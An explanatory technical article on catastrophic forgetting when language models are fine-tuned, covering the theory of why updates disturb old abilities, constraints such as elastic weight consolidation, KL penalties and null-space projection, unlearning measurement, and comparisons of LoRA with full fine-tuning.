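# Side effects of fine-tuning: what trained models lose when they are changed, and how constraints limit the loss

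## What fine-tuning changes, and how side effects are measured

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Developers use it to teach a language model a task, change how it answers, or stop it from revealing certain knowledge. It usually has other effects too. A model trained to answer medical questions better may get worse at arithmetic, and a model trained not to answer questions about one dangerous virus may lose facts about harmless ones. Researchers have studied such losses since the late 1980s under the names catastrophic interference and catastrophic forgetting. They have also found ways to limit the losses, but these usually involve a tradeoff, because methods that preserve old abilities can also limit the intended change.

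### Weights and gradient steps

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers by which it multiplies are its weights. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, sums up its errors in a single number (the loss), and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. A gradient step then moves all the weights at once in the direction that lowers the loss:

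new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, training programs refine the rule. AdamW, a common choice for language models, replaces the raw gradient with a running average and scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. It also shrinks every weight by a small fraction, which is called weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure.

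Developers apply such steps in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, comes next. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic for each step, but it starts from weights that already give the model many abilities, and its data involve only a few of them.

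A network with two weights is enough to show how training on a new task can damage performance on an old one. The network multiplies its first input by w1 and its second by w2, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2, the right answer for the old task. The new task requires the input (1, 0) to give 3, but the network gives 1. Because the second input is zero, the gradient for w2 is also zero, so training raises w1 to 3 and leaves w2 at 1. The network now gets the new task right, but the old input (1, 1) gives 4 instead of 2. Setting w1 to 3 and w2 to −1 would satisfy both tasks, but nothing in the new data causes training to lower w2.

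In a real network most weights, like w1, take part in many computations at once. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, French (1999) traced forgetting to this sharing, but noted that it also lets networks generalise to new inputs and cope with damaged ones. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by making the internal codes for different inputs overlap less. However, French reported that sparse codes, in which only a few units are active for any input, made networks worse at generalising and at telling inputs apart.

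### Stability and plasticity

Stability is how well a model keeps its existing abilities while someone changes it. Plasticity is how readily it takes on an intended change, including the removal of knowledge. The terms come from research on brains. Stephen Grossberg of Boston University named the "stability-plasticity dilemma", which Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, dates to a 1980 paper. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) asked how a system can resist fluctuations that don't affect its success and still adapt quickly to changes that do. His example was reaching for a seen object. An adult's hand-eye coordination seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when the adult puts on inverting prisms.

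Grossberg added that a single cell cannot distinguish a signal that matters from noise, because it computes only from the input it receives. Weights are similarly limited in a gradient step. In the example above, the gradient for w1 carried information about the new task but none about the old one.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how bad the problem could be in artificial networks. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. According to French, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. A second experiment copied a study in which people had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.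 The network lost the old pairs abruptly, whereas people had lost them gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave the network both lists together, it learned both, so the loss came from learning one list after the other rather than from a lack of capacity.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained a network on items in sequence, then used recognition tests to measure what it had retained. The network rapidly forgot well-learned items as it learned new ones. As learning went on, its ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also either declined or fluctuated, where one would expect practice to improve it. A simple count of lost answers would miss this second failure.

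It is unclear how far these well-known results apply to modern language models. The networks were tiny, and the addition network had learned only the ones facts before its second round of training. French describes later work by McRae and Hetherington in which networks were first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain, and catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning in that domain. Pretraining on text resembles that remedy, but it has not eliminated the problem. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost entirely lacking the human ability to keep learning without loss. The early figures show that the mechanism exists, but they can't be used to predict how many points a model will lose in a given fine-tuning run.

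### A second meaning of plasticity

Researchers use the word "plasticity" for two properties, and results about one are weak evidence about the other. One is how readily a model takes on a particular change. Han and colleagues measured it in base models by fine-tuning each on a task and then scoring it on that task. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay and found that the best base model was often not the best one to fine-tune. For one model of about a billion weights, trained on 140 tokens of text per weight, the usual decay setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a setting of 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Plasticity in this sense therefore depends partly on how the model was pretrained. The score after fine-tuning is only a rough measure of it, however, because the score also reflects what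 the model already knew about the task.

The other property is a network's ability to keep learning new things after long training, often on data that keep changing. Its decline is called loss of plasticity. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for partly resetting weights before new data arrive, lists signs that accompany the decline, including neurons that are nearly silent and internal features that have collapsed onto a few dimensions. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, since a network can retain everything it knew but learn new tasks badly, or learn new tasks readily but lose the old ones, as the addition network did. *FIRE* also notes that when developers still have the old data, forgetting concerns them less and loss of plasticity becomes the main difficulty. Loss of plasticity matters mainly for models that go through many changes in a row.

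### Removal on purpose and loss by accident

Losing knowledge can be desirable. Grossberg remarks that adults should not keep the motor settings that suited their infant bodies, and that catastrophic forgetting is a good property for this kind of learning. Developers of language models likewise want to remove some knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text and instructions for making a weapon. Unlearning means deliberately changing a trained model, without retraining it from scratch, so that it no longer has or shows specified knowledge. Forgetting refers only to unintended loss.

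An unlearning experiment needs two sets of data to distinguish the intended removal from side effects. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents what the model must keep. If the target is knowledge of how to grow a certain pathogen, the forget set might be papers and questions on that subject, and the retain set might be general text and ordinary microbiology. Many methods train on both sets, with one objective that pushes the model away from the forget set and another that limits changes in its behavior on the retain set.

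Low scores on the forget set alone prove very little, because a model that produces gibberish will also score low. Researchers therefore also report utility, the model's score on abilities that the change was supposed to spare. A retain set is only a sample of these abilities, so the utility score depends on what researchers thought to test. The riskiest losses are in legitimate knowledge closely related to the target, because it relies on the same weights and much the same internal features as the unwanted knowledge. For example, a model could lose its knowledge of harmless bacteria while its score on a general reading comprehension test stayed the same.

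Researchers have also measured forgetting in different ways. The two early studies counted an answer as forgotten when the network's outputs were no longer all within 0.5 of the right values. Hetherington and Seidenberg, as French recounts, instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network which seemed to have forgotten everything could recover it very quickly. Later work showed that some forgetting is harder to reverse. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that an ability has been erased, and in unlearning, a removal may be worthless if the ability can be quickly recovered.

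Measuring how far the weights have moved is quicker than running tests, but it can mislead, because the direction of a change can matter more than its length. Han and colleagues, in their work on FIRE, measure stability by the sum of squared differences between old and new weights. They prove that this distance sets an upper limit on how much the relations between a network's internal responses to different inputs can change, and that the limit depends on the size of the weights. The actual change can't be read from that limit. In the two-weight network, the move that ruined the old answer has a squared distance of 4, compared with 8 for the move that preserved it.

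### Comparing methods at the same gain

Suppose that method A raises a model's score on a new task by 5 points and lowers its utility by 2, while method B raises the score by 15 points and lowers utility by 6. Method A does less damage, but it also improves the score by only a third as much. Both methods lose 0.4 points of utility per point gained, but that ratio is a fair basis for comparison only if damage grows in proportion to the gain, which there is no general reason to expect.

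Comparing the two methods requires B's loss at the point when it had also gained 5 points. If B had lost only 1 point by then, it forgets less than A. If B had already lost 4 points, and lost only 2 more over the next 10 points of gain, then A forgets less for a change of this size. The original four numbers are consistent with either case. A matched comparison measures the side effects of both methods at the same amount of intended change.

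Researchers usually compare methods at equal gain with a trade-off curve, which plots loss of utility against gain for a series of models rather than one final model. They obtain the series by saving the model at intervals during training, or by repeating the run with different learning rates or different strengths of penalty on unwanted change. At any given gain, the method with the lower curve does less damage. Curves can cross, so that one method suits small changes and the other large ones. If method A never gains more than 8 points however long it trains, its loss cannot be compared with method B's at 15. A's good utility may simply reflect an unfinished change, since a rule that forbade every update would preserve utility perfectly.

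For unlearning, the horizontal axis is the fall in the score on the forget set, and the same reasoning applies. Comparisons easily go wrong here because a method that removes less will nearly always appear to do less damage to the rest of the model. Even the classic addition result is not matched in this sense, since French gives percentages by number of learning trials and doesn't say how many of the twos facts the network had learned at each point. The lack of matching hardly matters when the loss is total, but it matters a good deal when two methods differ by a point or two. A gap that small can also be noise, since a score near 50% on a test of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

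### Mixture-of-experts layers

A dense model uses all its weights on every input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A small layer called the router computes a score for each expert from the token's activations (the numbers that represent the token at that point in the network), selects the experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into mixing weights.

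If a layer's four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token and the router keeps the top two, only experts 1 and 2 run. The router computes their mixing weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each expert's score and dividing each result by their sum. That gives 7.39 and 2.72 out of 10.11, or 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 2.

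If fine-tuning raises expert 3's score from 0 to 0.9, this token is unaffected, because expert 3 is still in third place. A rise of 1.1 puts it ahead of expert 2. The router then picks experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29, and expert 2's contribution drops from 0.27 to zero. In a dense layer, a slight change in a weight generally changes the output only slightly, but here a tiny change in a score near the threshold can replace one expert's computation with another's. The swap does little harm if experts 2 and 3 would have produced nearly the same output for the token.

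An expert selection shift is a change, after an update, in which experts the router picks for the same input. It can happen even if the router's own weights are frozen. Each expert's score is the product of the router's weights and the incoming activations, so an update to earlier layers can change the activations enough that expert 3 outscores expert 2. This change in the activations is called representation drift. The shift also affects later training, because an expert that does not run on a token receives no gradient through its output. Once expert 3 has replaced expert 2, further training on that token changes expert 3's weights, which also changes what expert 3 does for other tokens.

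## Theory: why a change for one purpose alters other behaviour

A short calculation predicts the damage training did to the two-weight network in the previous section, and applies to a model of any size. It also leads to the main constraints developers put on fine-tuning and shows when protecting an old behaviour makes a new one impossible to learn.

### The old loss after an update

Write w for the trained weights, Δ for the update (the list of changes to all the weights) and L for the loss on data that represent the old abilities. For a small update, the Taylor expansion, a standard approximation, gives the old loss after the change:

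L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

The first-order term, g · Δ, is the dot product of the old loss's gradient and the update. It is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's sensitivity times the change in that weight. The second-order term contains the curvature matrix H, or Hessian, whose entries measure how fast each sensitivity changes as each weight changes.

When the update is a gradient step on a new task, Δ is minus the learning rate times the new task's gradient. To first order, the old loss then changes by minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. Training on the new task therefore lowers the old loss if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in broadly opposite directions. The old loss stays the same only if the gradients are perpendicular, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to ensure that they are.

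Single outputs follow a similar rule. A gradient step on one new example changes the output on an old input in proportion to the error on the new example times the dot product of the two outputs' gradients. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) collect these dot products in a matrix, the cross-task kernel, and use it to calculate, before any training on the new task, how much old predictions will drift. Their formula is exact when training changes only a linear output layer on top of frozen features. If earlier layers also change, the dot products change during training, and the formula holds only locally.

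A model that has finished training on the old data is near a minimum of L, where the gradient is close to zero. The first-order term then vanishes and this remains:

forgetting ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) derives an approximation for how much a model's loss on one task rises when it is then trained on a second. The approximate rise is at most half the largest curvature of the first task's loss in any direction, times the squared length of the update.

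In the two-weight network, the upper bound ranks the harmful and harmless moves in the wrong order. For squared error on the old input, (1, 1), the formula reduces to (Δ1 + Δ2)². It gives an increase in error of 4 for the harmful move, (2, 0), which is exactly right because the output went from 2 to 4, and no increase for the harmless move, (2, −2). The bound is 8 for the harmful move and 16 for the harmless one. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the bound tends to get looser as the number of weights grows, because an update is then unlikely to line up with the direction of greatest curvature.

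Whether a language model is near a minimum depends on which loss is measured. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) checks whether fine-tuned language models are near a minimum by inspecting their training losses and gradient sizes. But a minimum of the average loss over all the training text need not be a minimum for arithmetic or French, since the gradients for separate abilities can cancel out in the average. For a single ability, the first-order term in the change in loss may not be zero, and it can reflect either an improvement or a decline.

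Experiments support the role of curvature. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on two image tasks, using either ordinary settings or values of dropout, learning rate and batch size that lead to flatter minima. Forgetting of the first task was 19.4 on their measure with ordinary settings for both tasks, 4.8 with the flatter settings for the first task only, and 1.6 with the flatter settings for both. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues pretrained language models with an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss. Fine-tuning one of these models, with 60 million weights, on code raised its pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally trained model that reached the same loss on code.

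Curvature doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) objects that forgetting varies a great deal with the second task, even when the first minimum is the same. This counts against the upper bound, but the full formula allows for it because the second task determines Δ.

### Four constraints and what they need

Developers who fine-tune an existing model cannot choose its curvature, but they can limit how far the weights move and in which directions. A soft constraint penalizes unwanted change but still allows it, while a hard constraint rules it out. In the table below, w₀ is the starting weights and λ is the strength of the penalty.

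| Constraint | Effect on training | Type | What it must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | adds λ × ‖w − w₀‖² to the new loss | soft | the starting weights |
| Elastic weight consolidation | adds (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)² to the new loss | soft | the starting weights and one importance value Fᵢ per weight |
| Null-space projection | replaces each update Δ by PΔ, where P = I − X⁺X | hard | the directions that the retained inputs span, for each layer |
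| KL penalty | adds λ × the average of KL(p₀ ‖ p) over retained inputs | soft | a frozen copy of the model, and retained inputs or a way to generate them |

The distance penalty limits changes equally in all directions, as if the curvature were the same in each direction and equal changes did equal harm. Stopping training early has a similar effect without an explicit penalty.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which multiplies the squared change in each weight i by its Fisher information Fᵢ. This value is the squared derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to weight i, averaged over old examples. The idea is that the matrix of such values equals the curvature matrix near a minimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves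 the equality for a simple model whose output distribution exactly matches the data distribution at the minimum. A full matrix for a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one value for each weight.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries discards all information about how changes in different weights combine. In the two-weight network, both diagonal values are equal, so EWC's penalty depends only on how far the weights move. It therefore penalizes the harmless move more than the harmful one, because the harmless move is longer.

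Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Plain training destroyed performance on earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all weights protected the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC learned new tasks with little loss on the old ones. The advantage of weighting the penalty is disputed. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) cites three later studies in which an equal penalty did about as well.

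The KL penalty applies to the model's outputs and does not directly restrict its weights. For each retained input, the frozen copy assigns probabilities p₀ to the possible next tokens, and the model in training assigns probabilities p. The KL divergence is the sum of p₀ × ln(p₀/p) over all tokens. If the frozen copy gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. For small updates, the average divergence is close to ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the full Fisher matrix. EWC uses only the diagonal of F, so it in effect approximates a KL penalty. The KL penalty also stays accurate when the weights change a lot, because the training program recomputes it at every step. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty without any stored text, using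 retained inputs generated by the frozen model.

Projection multiplies an update by P = I − X⁺X, where the rows of X are the retained inputs to a layer and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix. This removes every component of the update that would alter the layer's output on those inputs. The remainder lies in the null space of X, so it leaves those outputs unchanged however large it is. However, each linearly independent retained input removes one direction in which the layer can learn. If a layer's inputs have 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 linearly independent examples would rule out every update.

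As Mirzadeh and colleagues describe it, orthogonal gradient descent protects directions given by the gradients of earlier tasks instead of their inputs. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) starts from the second-order formula and aims to keep updates out of high-curvature directions, which it approximates by decomposing the weight matrices.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear model with two weights must increase its output by 1 on the input (0.8, 0.6) and keep its output on (1, 0) the same. The smallest weight update that achieves the increase is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, but it also raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.8.

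Projection removes the first component of this update, leaving (0, 0.6). The old output, on (1, 0), then doesn't change, but the new one changes by only 0.36. To make the full change, training has to lengthen the update to (0, 1.67), which is 1.67 times as long as the update before projection.

The projected update is longer than the smallest one, so it can shift the output more on inputs that were not retained. On one such input, (0, 1), the smallest update would shift the output by 0.6 and the projected update shifts it by 1.67. If the new input is closer to the old one, say (0.99, 0.14), the projected update has a length of about 7 and shifts the output on (0, 1) by the same amount. If the two inputs are identical, no update can change the output on the new input and preserve it on the old one.

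In this example, a distance penalty reduces the side effect only by leaving the intended change incomplete. Adding 0.25 times the squared length of the update to the squared error makes the best update 0.8 times the smallest update that achieves the full change. The intended change falls from 1 to 0.8 and the side effect from 0.8 to 0.64. Their ratio is the same at any penalty strength, so a comparison at equal intended change would show no benefit from the penalty.

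In a linear model, a KL penalty amounts to penalising the squared shift in the old output. With enough training, this leads to the same update as projection, unless the old and new inputs are identical. In that case, projection blocks the change entirely, while a soft penalty allows part of it. If the penalty and the new objective have equal weight, the new output makes half of its intended change and the old output shifts by the same amount.

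Language models can also reach a point where no solution does well on both the old task and the new one. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish under a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

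### Forgetting in linear regression

Mathematicians can analyse forgetting over long sequences of tasks if the model is linear. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a single weight vector of limited length solves every task exactly, that the inputs are limited in size, and that each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights. The model is trained to convergence on each task without access to earlier data.

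Under these conditions gradient descent makes the smallest update that solves the current task. If w* is the shortest set of weights that solves all the tasks, then each round of training has this effect:

w_after − w* = P (w_before − w*)

Here P is the projector onto the null space of the new task's inputs. Projection never lengthens a vector, so the error vector, which is the difference between the weights and the joint solution, never grows. Performance on an old task can still get worse, because a shorter error vector may have a larger component along that task's inputs.

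Principal angles measure how two spaces are tilted against each other. When a model learns two tasks, once each, it forgets nothing, whatever the labels, only if every principal angle between the spaces spanned by the tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting, so very similar tasks and unrelated tasks are both safe.

This result differs from the worked example, where the trouble grew as the inputs became more similar, because it assumes a joint solution of limited length. If no solution may be longer than 1, then after training on (1, 0), a second task on (0.99, 0.14) can require a change of at most about 0.14, whereas the example required a change of 1. Similar tasks are therefore safe when similar inputs have similar right answers. Unlearning often breaks this condition, since a developer may want a model to fail on questions about one virus and still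 answer nearly identical questions about a harmless relative.

In longer sequences, the order of tasks strongly affects forgetting. Evron and colleagues prove that a model can forget almost everything when each task appears once, in an order chosen to cause forgetting. In their construction, consecutive tasks are similar, which keeps the weights far from the joint solution, but most of the early tasks are nearly at right angles to the last. Repeating the tasks in a cycle or drawing them at random makes forgetting shrink towards zero. However, the 2022 bound for random order grows with the number of weights, so it is of little use for large models.

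Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed that dependence. Their bound for random order falls with the fourth root of the number of tasks learned, whatever the size of the model, and it holds even if no task is ever repeated. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many tasks. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) proves that adding a distance penalty with a suitably increasing strength makes the bound inversely proportional to the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate. These proofs rely heavily on random order, which developers rarely choose because they fine-tune for instructions, safety and special skills in a deliberate sequence.

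Karpel and colleagues drop the assumption that one solution fits every task. Each task may have its own right answer and noisy labels, but the inputs must be random numbers drawn independently. The best fixed strength for a distance penalty then grows roughly as T/ln T, where T is the number of tasks, so the best penalty for 100 tasks is about five times as strong as for 10. If the right answers differ between tasks, the average error eventually rises as tasks accumulate, whatever fixed strength is used.

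### Distorted features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse a model with two linear layers. The first layer computes features, and the second, called the head, turns them into an answer. Unlike linear regression, this model has internal features that training can disturb. They assume that pretraining has produced nearly ideal features, that the head starts from random values or zero, and that the new training inputs cover only some of the possible directions. Training reduces squared error in infinitesimally small steps.

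In a small example of the problem, a model computes a single feature, x1 + x2, and multiplies it by a head that starts at 1. The correct output is 2(x1 + x2), but every training input has x2 = 0. Training the head alone raises it to 2, which is right for every input. Training both layers raises the head and the weight on x1 together until each is about 1.41 and their product is 2. The weight on x2 receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the model outputs about 1.41 instead of 2 on the input (0, 1), even though its training error is zero.

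In the general version, Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pretrained features are good enough, the error outside the training directions stays above a minimum throughout fine-tuning. Stopping early therefore does not solve the problem. Training the head first and then the whole model helps, because the features change less when the head is already good.

Experiments on image classifiers tested the idea with ten pairs of training and shifted test data. Fine-tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1% on familiar data and 59.3% on shifted data, compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for training only the head. Training the head first and then the whole network gave 85.7% and 68.9%.

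The internal measurements fit the theory less closely. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images will move more, but in the linear model, features outside the training directions don't move at all. The accuracy results are therefore stronger evidence for the remedy than for the exact mechanism.

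Two further cautions apply to language models. The measured loss is poor performance on the new task when inputs are unfamiliar, which is related to, but different from, forgetting an old ability. Fine-tuning a language model also usually keeps the pretrained output layer, so the mismatch caused by a randomly initialised one should be smaller.

### Where the derivations fail

The Taylor expansion is reliable only near the starting weights, and Mirzadeh and colleagues warn that it can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured pretraining loss of models with 60 million weights after fine-tuning on code. The formula usually overestimated the damage. Its predictions were accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but they got worse at higher rates and for models with longer pretraining. Overestimating the damage is safer than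 underestimating it, but no theorem guarantees that the formula will do the same for other models and tasks. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the curvature bound is meaningless once the weights have moved far, yet finds that curvature still correlates with forgetting in networks whose weights have moved that much.

Replacing the curvature matrix with Fisher information adds another source of error. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) explains that the formula then describes a proxy for the damage instead of approximating the old loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a sign of this in a network trained to play the video game Breakout. They added noise to the weights only in directions that had no influence on the output according to the Fisher matrix. This noise should have been harmless, but it hurt the score as much as noise that was merely stronger on the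 less important weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights didn't matter.

Every constraint except the distance penalty relies on examples of what to keep, and those examples can leave things out. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) estimates Fisher information for its image models from 200 examples, which it found were enough for a stable estimate. However, a stable estimate can still miss a rare ability, because an ability that is absent from the sample contributes nothing to the estimate.

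For projection, *SeqLoRA* (2026) proves that in one linear layer with fixed inputs, if the updates for different tasks are orthogonal, forgetting comes only from the part of the old inputs that lies outside the stored directions. Storing more directions shrinks that part but leaves less room for the intended change. A KL penalty also leaves gaps, because it holds the outputs steady only on text that the developer stored or the model generated.

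That proof also assumes fixed inputs, but in a deep network, representation drift changes the inputs to later layers. Suppose the model in the worked example is a late layer, and an update to earlier layers moves the retained activation from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.2). The projected update (0, 1.67) did not change the output on the old activation, but it shifts the output on the new one by 0.33. The output also changes because the late layer's original weights are applied to the new activation.

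Projecting the updates of every layer would, in principle, prevent this for the retained inputs. The first layer's outputs would stay the same, so the second layer would receive the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. This works only if the projection is exact at every layer, including those that pass information between tokens. If a developer projects the updates of only some layers, or stores only the most important directions, small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, whose projectors were not built to protect those changed inputs.

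## Experiments that limit which weights move and how far

Several widely used methods restrict the update to the model's weights, so they need no examples of the old abilities. They limit the update's size, cap its rank, fix its directions or confine it to one kind of layer. In the experiments below, researchers used these methods to add a skill, such as writing Python, and then measured the effect on other abilities.

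The standard objection to the success of methods that limit weight changes is that a model that learns less also forgets less. The simplest method shows how much of their success this could explain.

### Shortening the change

Weight interpolation takes a fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original:

w(t) = w₀ + t × (w₁ − w₀)

Interpolation sets the model's weights to (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁, where w₀ is the original weights, w₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses after training. Suppose the second-order formula for forgetting holds, so forgetting is proportional to t². Suppose also that the new task's loss is quadratic along the line between the two models and that fine-tuning has reached the lowest point on that line. The interpolated model then keeps 1 − (1 − t)² of the gain on the new task. At t = 0.7, it keeps 91% of the gain with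 49% of the forgetting.

This favors interpolation but makes it harder to compare methods. A method that gains a tenth less than another could forget half as much without moving the weights in a better direction. These figures are only a guide, because the formula is reliable only for small changes and test scores don't track losses exactly.

Interpolation sometimes gives the same result as training with a constraint. In the previous section's worked example, the distance penalty led to exactly the point t = 0.8 on the line to the smallest update. Weight averaging is a similar method that applies the mean of the changes in several models fine-tuned from the same start. When averaging four models, a change common to all of them keeps its full size, while a change that appears in only one shrinks to a quarter.

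### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix and learns a separate change to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights (4,096 × 4,096). With a rank r of 16, LoRA trains the matrices A (16 × 4,096) and B (4,096 × 16), which together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The scaling factor α sets how much the product BA changes the layer's weights. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

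The matrix A reduces each input to 16 numbers, and B turns these into a change in the output. If all 16 are zero, the layer's output is unchanged. The inputs for which this happens span at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. This resembles null-space projection, except that nothing keeps the remaining 16 directions away from the inputs that old abilities use. The cap on rank also doesn't limit how large the weight change can be. The smallest update in the worked example had rank 1, the lowest possible, and it still shifted the old output by 0.8.

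In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, and later work starts from their comparison. They trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on code or mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others made up to 16 passes (epochs) through much smaller sets of questions with answers. They measured coding skill with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and mathematical skill with GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school word problems. To measure retention, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

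At first sight the results support the objection. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on HumanEval and 54.5% on the retention tests. LoRA scored 22.4% and 61.7% at rank 256, and 16.2% and 63.5% at rank 16, so each step down in learning came with a step up in retention. But Biderman and colleagues also tested models at many points during training, which makes closer matches possible:

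| Training data | LoRA, rank 256: new skill / retention | Full fine-tuning: new skill / retention |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% / 61.7% (20 billion tokens) | 21.8% / 59.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% / 63.1% (4 epochs) | 49.7% / 44.6% (8 epochs) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% / 62.0% (16 billion tokens) | 22.4% / 62.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 62.5% / 59.9% (4 epochs) | 64.1% / 59.9% (2 epochs) |

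On raw code, LoRA's advantage in retention falls from 7.2 points to 1.8 when it is compared with full fine-tuning at the same level of learning. On coding questions, the advantage remains large. Longer training doesn't explain it, since full fine-tuning after four epochs had a lower HumanEval score than LoRA (47.0%) and still retained only 51.2%. A HumanEval score is based on 164 problems and can be off by about four points, but that is small compared with the retention gap of 12 to 18 points.

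On mathematics, LoRA had no such advantage. With 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on GSM8K and LoRA 20.2%, with almost equal retention. Much of that text is ordinary English, so learning it probably required less change to what the model already did. For all four rows, Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates for their effect on the new skill, so full fine-tuning might have forgotten less at a lower rate.

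On the coding questions, models trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, learned and forgot about as much as models trained with full fine-tuning. Restraint in general therefore doesn't explain LoRA's result on these data.

### When LoRA learns as much

In 2025 John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Their *LoRA Without Regret* notes that a large model's weights may take up a terabit, while the data for post-training may hold only a gigabit or a megabit of information, so the small set of new weights that LoRA trains could be enough to store it. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the work with its own software, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that a well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

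How well LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends a good deal on the configuration. chrisg777's notes on the study, in *LoRA Without Regret*, give the conditions as small or medium-sized datasets, adapters on the feed-forward layers as well as on attention, and a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, which the notes attribute to training a product of two matrices rather than to the low rank. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated part of the work on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. With little data (6,400 examples in the supervised runs), LoRA again matched full fine-tuning, and its best learning rate was again about ten times higher.

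This fits the earlier results, in which LoRA fell behind on billions of tokens of raw text but caught up on question-and-answer data at high rank. These findings show that developers can often teach the new skill equally well with either method, and so can compare forgetting fairly, but they don't show which method forgets less.

### What differs inside the weights

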